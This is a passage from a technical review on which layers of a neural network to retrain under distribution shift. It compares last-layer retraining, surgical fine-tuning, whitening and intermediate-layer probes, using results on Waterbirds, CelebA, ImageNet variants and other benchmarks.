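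A feature extractor trained without any Waterbirds images did far better on Waterbirds than one trained on Waterbirds alone. The Waterbirds training set is too small to teach a ResNet-50 much about birds. The 94% accuracy on grey backgrounds is therefore weak evidence that ERM *learns* the core feature under a perfect correlation, since the network probably had most of that feature before training on Waterbirds and only needed to keep it.

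CelebA is better evidence because it has over 30 times as many images, and the extractor learned most of what it needed from them without pretraining. In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues used a pretrained extractor, removed all blond men from its training data, and used them only to refit the classifier. Worst-group accuracy rose from 21.7% to 89.0%. Evidently the extractor could learn about blond hair from women and about men from non-blond men, and the classifier could combine the two.

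Training settings matter much less after retraining than before. One Waterbirds network, trained with stronger weight decay, had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%. DFR raised it to 88.0%, about five points below the best configuration tested.

Kirichenko and colleagues also applied DFR to an ImageNet network that tends to judge objects by texture instead of shape. They refitted its last layer on ordinary ImageNet images and "stylized" copies in which a style-transfer algorithm had replaced the textures. They compared the result with a whole network trained on the same mixture. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, accuracy was 23.8% for the original network, 27.2% with the new classifier and 27.6% for the whole network trained on the mixture. On ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark, the figures were 39.8%, 40.7% and 45.7%. The new classifier therefore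 achieved about nine tenths of the whole network's gain on ImageNet-R but only about a seventh of its gain on ImageNet-C. So even for one network and one set of retraining images, the share of the error due to the classifier depends on the shift.

### A challenge from skin images

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, 46% of the benign lesions have a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones do. A network could learn that a patch means "benign", which would be dangerous. Le and colleagues pasted patches into some malignant images to complete the balanced sets.

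| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

They report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst under ERM. After retraining, accuracy is lowest on benign lesions without a patch, so by the usual definition worst-group accuracy rose only to 77.7%.

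The ERM column also makes it doubtful that the patch was the main problem, since pasting one onto a malignant lesion barely changed the original network's accuracy. A likelier cause of the errors is that benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in training. The balanced set has equal numbers of each, so much of the gain may come from correcting for class proportions, which requires changing only the constants c. For lesions without a patch, the average of the two classes' accuracies rose only from 79% to 82%.

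After retraining, a patch has a larger effect than before, and it raises accuracy in both classes. This may be because the new classifier learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, since pasted patches appeared only on malignant lesions in the balanced set too.

Le and colleagues looked for the cause in the features. Even after DFR had set 96% of the weights to zero, maps of the image regions behind each prediction still highlighted the patch in some cases. Some features responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when there was one, so a single weight couldn't keep the response to the lesion and discard the response to the patch.

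This is a plausible way for last-layer retraining to fail, but the evidence for it is thin. Le and colleagues chose the example images and features by hand, and they concede that the maps may be inaccurate. A linear classifier could also sometimes cancel the patch's effect on a mixed feature by subtracting a feature that responds only to patches. Le and colleagues leave open whether logistic regression or the features are at fault.

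### Why retraining works

DFR needs labels for the spurious attribute, at least on the held-out set. In 2023, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported a "free lunch": retraining could help even when the held-out set was an ordinary sample of the training data, with the same imbalance. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this result in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

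Their first hypothesis had two parts. The first was neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class tend to converge on a single point late in training. The majority group would determine where that point lies, so the classifier would fit the majority. Held-out images do not collapse in this way, so a classifier refitted on them would learn from minority-group features that are still distinct. The second part was that logistic regression trained by gradient descent slowly approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. In some settings, this classifier also performs best on the worst-performing group.

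They found no support for either part. They measured collapse as the ratio of the spread of features within classes to the spread between class means, which falls to zero when collapse is complete. The ratio did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training, and it was similar on training and held-out images. The refitted classifiers also did not reach the maximum-margin solution in ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in a group was a poor predictor of the group's test accuracy, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds and no higher than 0.53 on any dataset.

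They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, in both the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the total number of examples fixed. The ERM networks used for comparison also trained on the held-out examples, so retraining had no advantage in data. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt performance when the held-out set was less balanced.

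Worst-group accuracy after retraining the classifier at a given balance was also close to that of a whole network trained at the same balance. The correlation between the two averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only about 0.75 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. This is some of the best evidence that the classifier is at fault, because if imbalanced training had damaged the features, a new classifier on top of them should have done clearly worse than a whole network trained on balanced data.

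The free lunch from retraining had ordinary causes. On CelebA and CivilComments, the earlier study had balanced the classes during ERM by showing examples from the rarer class more often. This can badly reduce worst-group accuracy, so the study was comparing retraining with a weak baseline. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set.

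Hill and colleagues explain another method, automatic feature reweighting, in a similar way. It refits the last layer with a weight for each held-out example i proportional to

β exp(−γ pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class, β corrects for the size of the class and γ ≥ 0 is a tuning parameter. With γ = 4, an example with pᵢ = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class with pᵢ = 0.9. Examples that the original network gets wrong come disproportionately from the minority groups, so this has much the same effect as balancing the groups without knowing which example belongs to which.

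MultiNLI fits the pattern less well. Its worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, and in the tests of class balancing, ERM beat every version of retraining. Hill and colleagues also note that nobody has a substantial theoretical explanation of why networks learn the core feature alongside the spurious one, although all last-layer methods depend on networks doing so.

### How much weight to give a rare class

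DFR balances the groups by discarding data. The alternative is to keep everything and give rare examples more weight in the loss, usually in inverse proportion to their frequency. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this is too little when the retraining set is small. Their theory covers two classes with normally distributed features and a classifier fitted by squared error. Let δ be the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples, and let π be the share of the rarer class. The weight on that class that makes the two error rates equal is

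ρ = (1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ).

The first term is the usual weight. The second is zero when data are unlimited or the classes are equally common. If one example in five belongs to the rarer class and there are five examples per feature, then π = δ = 0.2 and the weight should be 7 instead of the usual 4.

In this case the correction matters little. If each class mean is two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, solving their equations gives an error rate in the worse class of 5.6% with a weight of 4 and 5.5% with a weight of 7. Discarding data gives a much higher error rate of 9.1%. The correction grows as δ approaches 2π, and beyond that point no weight can make the error rates equal.

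Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula by retraining the last layer of a ResNet-34 on CelebA, with straight hair as the rarer class, and on an imbalanced set of trucks and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. They calculated δ from the number of directions that contain 99% of the variance, three for CelebA and two for CIFAR-10, rather than from the full length of z. With only 20 retraining images, the formula gives aeroplanes, 9% of the data, a weight of about 21 instead of 10. When images were scarce, the larger weights clearly improved accuracy in the worse class on both datasets, though on CelebA the formula's weight was not exactly the best one.

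These experiments concern rare classes, not groups defined by a spurious attribute, although the theory would also allow weights on groups. They still suggest that studies that refit a classifier on very few examples can underestimate how good the features are.

### Whitening the features first

Even with the data and features fixed, the way the classifier is fitted can make it depend on the background. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show how this follows from the usual penalty on squared weights. Split z into uncorrelated directions, and let λₖ be the variance along direction k. If vₖ is the change in the score when z moves one standard deviation along that direction, the penalty is proportional to

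Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ.

A direction with more variance therefore needs a smaller squared weight to have the same influence on the score. If the background feature has five times the standard deviation of the bird feature, it needs a squared weight 25 times smaller. The maximum-margin classifier is also biased toward high-variance directions, but the argument holds even if training does not reach that classifier, so it is compatible with the negative results of Hill and colleagues.

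Whitening removes the preference by giving every direction a variance of one. Domain-Adjusted Regression uses a similar step to align different domains, whereas Holstege and colleagues whiten all the training features together and need no domain or group labels. When there are few examples relative to the number of features, they adjust the estimated variances to avoid inflating directions that contain only noise.

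In a simulation, the spurious feature had five times the scale of the core feature and agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples. Many other features were pure noise. The ordinary classifier used the spurious feature for most examples and fitted the exceptions with noise. For a maximum-margin classifier fitted after whitening, the paper derives the limit as the numbers of examples and noise features grow together, with more noise features than examples. In this limit, with the simulation's settings, the core feature contributes about 46 times as much to the score as the spurious one.

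In the experiments on real data, networks were fine-tuned as usual and the last layer was refitted on the training features, with the spurious correlation still present. On Waterbirds, whitening the features before refitting raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardization, which rescales each feature but leaves the features correlated. Accuracy also improved significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Since neither the extractor nor the training images changed, part of the error on the image datasets must come from how the classifier was fitted, in addition to the lack of balanced data.

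On Waterbirds, the whitened classifier relied on directions with much less variance than those the ordinary classifier used. So the directions that Stromberg and colleagues leave out of their count, which together hold 1% of the variance, may still contain useful information.

Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The main weakness of whitening is that it assumes the features with the most variance are the spurious ones. Holstege and colleagues suggest that this assumption fails on MultiNLI, where negation words may not be a high-variance feature and may be needed to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

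## The case that early layers need correcting

On corrupted images, Kirichenko and colleagues' method of retraining just the classifier achieved only a small part of the gain from retraining the whole network. Lee and colleagues suggest retraining the layers near the input instead.

### Surgical fine-tuning

Their method, surgical fine-tuning, retrains one block of consecutive layers on a small labelled sample from the target and freezes the rest of the network. The classifier counts as a block of its own, so last-layer retraining is a special case. The main experiment had four steps:

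1. Train a ResNet on the source.
2. Retrain one block on the target sample, trying three learning rates and using held-out target images to decide when to stop.
3. Do the same for every other block and for the whole network, with three random seeds each.
4. Test on the remaining target images.

Lee and colleagues expected the best block to depend on the type of shift. For input-level shifts they used CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C at the highest severity. For feature-level shifts they used Living-17 and Entity-30, in which the target contains new varieties of each class, such as different kinds of vegetables. For output-level shifts they used Waterbirds and CelebA, with balanced groups as the target, and CIFAR-Flip, an artificial task that keeps the CIFAR-10 images but changes each label y, numbered from 0 to 9, to 9 − y. The target samples ranged from 400 images for Waterbirds and CelebA to 5,000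 for ImageNet-C.

The table gives target accuracy in percent. The best block is the one with the highest accuracy on held-out target images.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Whole network | Best single block | Which block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First |
| ImageNet-C | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First |
| Living-17 | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | Middle |
| Entity-30 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle |
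| CIFAR-Flip | 0.0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last layer |
| Waterbirds | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | Last layer |
| CelebA | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last layer |

The best block was in the expected place on all seven datasets. Its lead over the whole network was often small, however. On Living-17 the lead was 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.7 for the whole network alone, and on Waterbirds it was 1.9 points, with a standard error of 1.2 for each method. (The unadapted scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are too low to be averages over balanced groups, so the figures for these two datasets are presumably worst-group accuracies.)

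Retraining the whole network could in principle reproduce any change to a single block, so retraining one block can work better only because labels are scarce. With few labels, retraining everything tends to overfit and damage layers that already worked well enough. On CIFAR-10-C, retraining the first block helped even with one labelled image per class, but its advantage over retraining the whole network shrank as the number of labelled images grew. The experiment therefore shows which layers are most efficient to retrain with few labels, but retraining other layers may also be able to remove the error.

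Lee and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with a vision transformer from CLIP. Accuracy was 65.6% without adaptation, 72.6% with a new classifier, 77.3% after retraining the whole network and 86.1% after retraining the third of four transformer blocks. The new classifier improved accuracy only about a third as much as retraining the best block did. Each class had 50 labelled images, so a lack of labels is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

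### Hospitals and satellite images

Lee and colleagues also tested two natural shifts. Camelyon-17, the set of tissue images from different hospitals, should be close to an input-level shift because lighting and processing vary between hospitals. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, and the target region was Africa. Lee and colleagues consider this closer to a feature-level shift because the shape and spacing of buildings vary by region. They used only 100 labelled images for Camelyon-17 and 62 for FMoW, one per class.

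Both tests used CLIP vision transformers, whose first layer, the embedding layer, turns image patches into vectors. The table gives accuracy in percent for each choice of layers to retrain, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets. Lee and colleagues used two training algorithms, SGD and AdamW, for both the source training and the retraining. ViT-L/14 is a larger network than ViT-B/16.

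| Test | None | Embedding layer | First three blocks | Last three blocks | Last layer | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon-17, ViT-B/16, SGD | 86.2 | 95.6 (0.4) | 92.5 (0.5) | 87.5 (4.1) | 90.1 (1.5) | 92.3 (1.7) |
| Camelyon-17, ViT-B/16, AdamW | 96.2 | 96.9 (0.1) | 95.0 (0.2) | 96.6 (0.1) | 96.7 (0.1) | 96.4 (0.4) |
| FMoW, ViT-B/16, SGD | 35.5 | 36.0 (0.1) | 39.8 (1.0) | 44.9 (2.6) | 36.9 (5.5) | 38.9 (0.5) |
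| FMoW, ViT-B/16, AdamW | 41.7 | 41.8 (0.1) | 26.7 (1.3) | 46.1 (2.3) | 42.6 (0.1) | 29.2 (2.6) |
| FMoW, ViT-L/14, AdamW | 50.3 | 50.1 (1.6) | 51.6 (0.9) | 52.4 (0.6) | 52.3 (0.3) | 52.9 (1.2) |

With SGD, the results match the expected pattern. On Camelyon-17, retraining the embedding layer gives 95.6%, compared with 90.1% for retraining the last layer. On FMoW, retraining the last three blocks gives 44.9%, compared with 36.9% for the last layer. The FMoW result is much less certain, because there were only three runs and the standard error of the 8-point difference is about 3.5 points. One image per class is also very little data to fit a 62-class classifier, so the last layer's score probably understates how well a classifier could do with the existing features.

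The AdamW results weaken the case considerably. On Camelyon-17, the network trained with AdamW scores 96.2% before it sees any target labels, which is higher than any SGD result with target labels. The embedding layer's lead over the last layer falls from 5.5 points to 0.2. Most of the error that retraining the embedding layer had removed therefore seems to depend on how the network was trained on the source data, not only on the difference between hospitals. On FMoW, retraining the last three blocks is still best for the smaller network. For the larger one, retraining the whole network is now best, but retraining only the last layer comes within 0.6 points of it.

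### Earlier evidence from single layers

Royer and Lampert (2020) had already found, in *A Flexible Selection Scheme for Minimum-Effort Transfer Learning*, that early layers can be the best ones to retrain. They retrained one unit at a time, either a layer or a small group of layers. In one test they converted the colour channels of ImageNet photographs from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value. The correct class was then among the network's five highest scores for only 38% of images. With about 12 labelled images per class, training a new classifier raised this to 53%, retraining the whole network to 69%, and retraining the best single unit to 86%.

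The best units were mostly early for noise and colour changes and nearer the middle for rotation and scaling. When a network trained on photographs was used to recognise art, cartoons or sketches, the best unit was often a later one. This did not seem to hold when going from drawings to photographs. Royer and Lampert concluded that the best unit "does not follow an obvious pattern".

Retraining a later unit is still different from retraining only the classifier. In Royer and Lampert's experiment on the PACS sketches, with 200 labelled images per class, accuracy was 76.7% with a new classifier, 87.5% after retraining the whole network and 92.4% after retraining the best unit. The new classifier was therefore 10.8 points behind the whole network, whereas in Iwasawa and Matsuo's PACS result it came within 4.4 points. Iwasawa and Matsuo's network had already trained on the other PACS domains,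 while Royer and Lampert's had trained only on ImageNet. Training on several styles may have made the features good enough for a new classifier.

Brain scans allow a fairer comparison of early and late layers. In *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones*, Shirokikh, Zakazov and colleagues (2020) trained networks to outline the brain in MRI scans from six combinations of scanner maker and magnetic field strength. They scored how closely the predicted outline matched the true one, with 1 as a perfect match. Networks scored 0.85 to 0.89 on the type of scanner they were trained on but as low as 0.09 on another.

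They then retrained either the first three or the last three convolutional layers. Both groups have the same number of parameters, so size could not explain a difference in results. Retraining the first layers worked better for almost every amount of labelled data, and it also beat retraining the whole network when labels were very scarce. This is probably because scanners mainly affect the brightness of an image and not the shape of the brain in it.

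In *Anatomy of Domain Shift Impact on U-Net Layers in MRI Segmentation*, a follow-up on the same scans, Zakazov, Shirokikh and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to select which blocks to retrain. It mostly selected blocks in the first half of the segmentation network, but not the very first layers.

### Why the best layer depends on the shift

Lee and colleagues support their experiments with a theory of two-layer networks that predict a number,

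f(x) = v · φ(Bx).

The matrix B is the first layer and the vector v is the last. The function φ is ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero. The analysis assumes source training reached zero error.

Their first proposition covers the case where every target input is Ax, a source input x distorted by an invertible matrix A, and the correct output is the same as for x. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ removes the error completely, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing v alone is not always enough. For example, if all entries of Bx are positive on the source and A reverses the sign of every input, φ sets every feature to zero and no v can recover the output.

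A milder distortion can discard part of the information. Suppose x has two entries, both positive on the source, and the correct output is x₁ − x₂. A network with B equal to the identity matrix and v = (1, −1) computes this exactly. If the target reverses the sign of the second entry, the source inputs (3, 1) and (3, 2), with correct outputs 2 and 1, become (3, −1) and (3, −2). The frozen first layer turns both into the features (3, 0), so the network outputs 3 for both, with a mean squared error of 2.5.

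If these two inputs are equally common and make up the whole target distribution, the best new last layer reduces the error to 0.25. It gives 1.5 for both inputs because the features no longer distinguish them. A new first layer that undoes the reversal of the second entry brings the error to zero. The last layer can remove 90% of the error here even though the distortion is entirely in the input.

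The second proposition concerns changed outputs. Suppose the inputs stay the same but every correct output is multiplied by a constant t. Replacing v with tv always works, but changing B can fail if t is negative. For example, if t = −1 and the original outputs were positive, the network must produce negative numbers, which it can't do for any B if all entries of v are positive. If t is positive, multiplying B by t has the same effect as multiplying v by t, so the last layer doesn't need to change.

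The propositions show that either layer can be the only one able to correct a shift, but real corruptions do not always meet their assumptions. Lee and colleagues note that the first proposition covers brightness changes and Gaussian blur but not pixelation, which is not invertible. It does not cover random noise either, because noise changes every image differently and no fixed matrix can undo it. The first layer of an image network usually applies small local filters, so it may be unable to implement BA⁻¹ even when A is invertible.

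### How retraining everything can cause forgetting

Neither proposition explains why retraining the first layer could beat retraining the whole network. Lee and colleagues' Theorem 1 does, for a network without φ, when the target contains inputs in directions that never occurred in the source. It states that for any δ > 0 there is a shift and a sample size for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, retraining the first layer ends with zero target error, while retraining both layers never reaches it at any point in training.

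An example with one feature shows how this happens. Let f(x) = v(b · x), where v is a number and b is a vector, and let the correct output be x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃. In the source data, x₃ is always zero, and training ends with v = 1 and b = (1, 1, 0). The labelled target sample includes inputs along the x₁ and x₃ axes but happens to include none with a nonzero x₂.

Retraining only b gives (1, 1, 3), which is correct for every input. If v is trained too, gradient descent with very small steps keeps v² − |b|² constant, here at −1. Fitting the sample then requires v ≈ 1.78 and b ≈ (0.56, 1, 1.69). The second entry of b stays at 1 because no example in the sample affects it. The output for the input (0, 1, 0) therefore rises to 1.78 from the correct value of 1, which the network had learned from the source.

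The proof holds only if there are enough labelled examples to cover the new directions, but fewer than the number of directions in the source. For example, if there is one new direction and δ is 0.05, 37 examples are enough, provided the source has at least 38 directions. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error from forgetting, so it can't predict the 2.9-point lead on CIFAR-10-C. It also compares tuning the first layer with tuning the whole network, not with tuning the last layer.

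### Choosing layers by their gradients

Trying every block takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to choose. For each set of weights or biases θ, with gradient g of the loss on the target sample, they computed the relative gradient norm,

‖g‖ / ‖θ‖.

Auto-RGN computes the ratio of gradient size to parameter size for each layer. A large ratio means that reducing the loss calls for a large change relative to the current size of the parameters. In each epoch, the method rescales the ratios to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's learning rate by its rescaled ratio, so layers with relatively small gradients hardly change. In a test with noise added to chosen blocks, it gave the highest learning rates to those blocks.

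On the seven datasets with real images, Auto-RGN averaged 80.7%, compared with 79.8% for retraining the whole network and 82.7% for retraining the best single block. It achieved only about 30% of the gain from trying every block. It did worst on the datasets where retraining the last layer worked best. On Waterbirds and CelebA it was no better than retraining the whole network, and on CIFAR-Flip it gained 1.8 of a possible 7.9 points. A second method, which froze layers whose gradients varied too much between images, reached only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip.

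Royer and Lampert's shortcut used accuracy instead of gradients to choose which unit to retrain. They retrained the whole network once, copied its units one at a time into the original network and checked which copy raised validation accuracy the most. Then they retrained that unit alone. This takes two training runs regardless of the number of units. Across 72 combinations of shift and sample size, the shortcut achieved or tied for the best accuracy 41 times, compared with 60 for trying every unit and 26 for always retraining the whole network.

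A more exhaustive test found that gradient norms were of little use for picking the best layers. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, divided a ResNet-18 into seven groups of layers and retrained three of them to correct its mistakes on CIFAR-10. An earlier version of the paper claimed that gradients on the misclassified images identified the right groups. When Pasichnyk tried all 35 combinations of three groups, the one selected using gradients ranked 11th, no better than chance. Combinations that included the group with the largest gradients did better on average than those without it, and retraining the groups with the smallest gradients did the most harm. The test did not involve a distribution shift, but it suggests that gradients may be better for ruling layers out than for picking the best ones.

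However, gradients also depend on a layer's position. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned 15 language models on various objectives and measured how much each layer's output changed. In 189 of 190 ordinary runs, the change increased toward the end of the network. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the weights of one large model, with very small changes in the early layers and a steady rise after the midpoint.

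Later layers are closer to the loss and tend to receive larger updates, so Billa repeated some runs with the relative update size equal across layers. The pattern persisted in 10 of 12 cases for models that apply their attention and feed-forward steps in sequence, but in only 2 of 8 for small models that apply them in parallel. Update size therefore explains part of the pattern in at least some models, and the fact that late layers change most in ordinary fine-tuning is weak evidence that they are the ones that need correcting.

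Some methods for language models still use gradients to choose which layers to train. *Aletheia* (2026) measures gradients on five batches of data and trains only the layers where they are largest. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) instead chooses layers by how similar their outputs are to their inputs.

### Tests on transformers and language

Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of whether the type of shift determines which layers to retrain. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, they studied five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They fine-tuned one region of each model at a time and measured how far that region's parameters moved relative to their original size.

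In all five models, the vision encoder had to change most when lighting and colour shifted, and the language layers had to change most when instructions were reworded. New objects affected both the vision encoder and the part that produces the movements. For every combination of model and shift, the region that changed most was the same on a second benchmark. Syed and colleagues caution that a large region may change a lot because it is compensating for errors elsewhere, but the regions that changed most also tended to recover the most task success.

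This supports the idea that a change in one mechanism calls for retraining one part of a model. It is weaker evidence about early and late layers within a single image network. These models have separate parts for images and language, so it's not surprising that a change in wording mainly affects the language part.

Adapting only one region worked less well when several shifts occurred at once. Syed and colleagues combined all their simulated shifts and gave each method the same number of trainable parameters. For the largest model, the success rate was 23.4% without adaptation, 56.1% when they adapted only the dominant region and 62.4% when they spread the parameters evenly. Dividing the parameters according to each region's estimated need gave 73.4%, close to the 74.6% for fine-tuning everything. Adapting only the dominant region did worse than spreading the parameters evenly in all five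 models. Real datasets often combine several kinds of shift, so this seriously limits retraining a single block.

On a physical robot given reworded instructions, adapting mainly the late language layers gave 21 successes in 30 attempts, compared with 7 for spreading about the same number of parameters evenly and 22 for full fine-tuning. But when clutter partly hid the object the robot had to handle, no single region stood out, and no way of distributing the parameters was significantly better than the others.

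A result on vision transformers fits the first-block rule poorly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned networks on blurred or noisy images and tracked the probability of the correct class from layer to layer. The networks that did best on corrupted images gave the correct class a higher probability than the others did only in the middle-to-late layers, but under the rule, the correction should occur near the input. This does not refute the rule, because the probability at a layer also depends on all the layers before it. A correction in an early layer might affect the probability only after later layers have turned it into information about the class.

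In language, even identifying the type of shift is difficult. In *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders*, Lodha, Belapurkar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned up to five layers of BERT on standard language tasks. They used 100 examples per task to choose the layers by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each layer's parameters. On almost all tasks, performance was within about five percentage points of fine-tuning every layer. It was worse on some tasks that require judging whether one statement follows from another.

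Lodha and colleagues also sorted the tasks by the type of shift they thought each involved, and concluded that their method failed when language had changed over time. They based this conclusion on two tasks they judged sensitive to such change, not on texts from different periods. Their experiments show that adapting a few layers can often be enough for a new task, but they don't test whether a particular shift belongs to a particular layer.

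*LinguaMap* (2026) applies an idea similar to Lee and colleagues' output-level case. To keep a language model answering in the intended language, it typically fine-tunes only the last few layers, where behaviour specific to the output language emerges. Even this method retrains more than the final linear layer.

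## The case that the last feature layers lose information

Retraining early layers makes sense if the problem starts near the input. But the middle layers may represent target data well, and the layers after them may discard information the classifier needs. Each layer receives only the output of earlier layers, so the final features z can't contain information about the input that the middle layers lack, but they can contain less.

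Suppose a middle layer outputs two numbers, s for an object's shape and c for its colour. On the source, both are +1 for class A and −1 for class B. If the next layer outputs only their sum, z = s + c, then z is 2 for A and −2 for B, which separates the classes. Suppose the colours swap on the target, so that c = −s. Then z is 0 for every input, and no classifier on z can tell A from B. A linear probe on the middle layer could still use s to classify every input correctly.

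However, the probe would need target labels to do so, because source labels do not show that colour is unreliable. With the usual penalty on squared weights, a probe fitted on the source would weight s and c equally, and its score on the target would also be 0. Fitting a probe with target labels therefore tests what information a layer contains, while fitting it with source labels tests whether the layer makes the right information the easiest to use.

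### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained several kinds of network on small images and fitted a linear probe to each layer. In a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the probe on layer 7 already reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. In a 34-layer ResNet, the probe reached that level at layer 20. They call the layers after this point the tunnel.

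Accuracy on the source hardly changes across the tunnel, but the features become much simpler. Masarczyk and colleagues measured this by numerical rank, the number of singular values of the features' covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest. This is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary noticeably. In the tunnel of the VGG network, the rank falls to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Features of images in the same class move closer together, and the class centres move apart. Although the tunnel's weights change little in training, resetting them to their initial values badly damaged performance.

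Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes to their layers to distinguish ten classes from CIFAR-100. The probes were usually most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel. Within the tunnel, accuracy fell along with the rank. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels.

This test uses classes that the network was not trained on. A network can learn to separate cats from ships without preserving the differences between two kinds of flower. Under most distribution shifts, however, the target has the same classes that the features were trained to separate. The tunnel effect shows that late layers can discard information, but not that they discard the information needed for a shifted version of the same task.

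The effect also depends heavily on the training data. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 probes. They measured the strength of a tunnel by

r = 100 × aₚ / aₘ,

where aₚ is the accuracy of a probe on the penultimate layer and aₘ is that of the best probe on any layer. Averaged over eight new datasets, r was below 80% for 39 of the networks and at least 95% for only 4.

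Cropping and flipping the training images raised the average r from 64% to 78%. Going from an 11-layer to a 17-layer network lowered it from 89% to 69%. Spreading the same number of training images over more classes greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding images to each class had little effect. Of eight popular networks pretrained on the full ImageNet dataset, only two versions of ResNet-50 had a tunnel, and it was weak. Harun and colleagues conclude that no tunnel forms if the training data are diverse enough.

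Most of the refitting experiments on domain generalization and spurious correlations also use ResNet-50, so the network's features may have lost a little information before fine-tuning began. Fine-tuning on PACS, which has seven classes, or Waterbirds, which has two, could have removed more.

Harun and colleagues also dispute the claim that the tunnel does little. They trained a ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet classes and then on 50 others, saving the network after each stage. Replacing the first saved network's tunnel with the second's cut accuracy on the first 50 classes from 64% to 38%. Masarczyk and colleagues had seen no loss from such a swap on CIFAR-10. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) still builds on the original finding, with a method that removes late layers during training once it detects that they have become a tunnel.

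### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described an extreme form of this compression, neural collapse, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. It develops when training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly. As the features of each class converge on a single point, the class means move to the corners of a simplex, where every pair is equally far apart, and each classifier template lines up with the mean of its class.

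Training with cross-entropy encourages this arrangement because the loss keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others, even when accuracy can't improve. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), later theoretical work showed that the collapsed arrangement minimizes the loss under mild conditions.

If the collapse were complete for all inputs, z would identify only the class that the network had assigned to an image. An image of a dog that was mapped to the point for cats would have the same features as an image of a cat, and no new classifier could separate them. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes such an encoding as too lossy to preserve information about the data.

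Real networks do not fully reach this limit. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images. It also reports settings where more collapse on the training images was associated with worse performance on test data and on new tasks. On the spurious-correlation benchmarks, Hill and colleagues found that even the training features did not collapse, and that collapse did not explain why last-layer retraining works. Neural collapse therefore describes the direction in which training moves the features, but how much useful information they lose has to be measured.

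### Probes on every layer

Uselis and Oh, in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, measured it for shifts in which the classes stay the same. They used nine datasets, by their count, including Waterbirds, CelebA, the corruption benchmarks and several variants of ImageNet. The procedure was as follows:

1. Take a network already trained on the source and freeze it.
2. Fit a linear classifier to the output of each layer, or of each block of layers in a ResNet.
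3. Choose the earlier layer whose classifier does best on shifted images.
4. Compare it with a linear classifier fitted to z.

They fitted the classifiers on either source data or target data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for both versions. For these three datasets, the target data are a held-out set with equal numbers from each group, as in Deep Feature Reweighting. MultiCelebA is a harder version of CelebA with several spurious attributes.

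| Dataset | Source data, z | Source data, best earlier layer | Balanced data, z | Balanced data, best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 |

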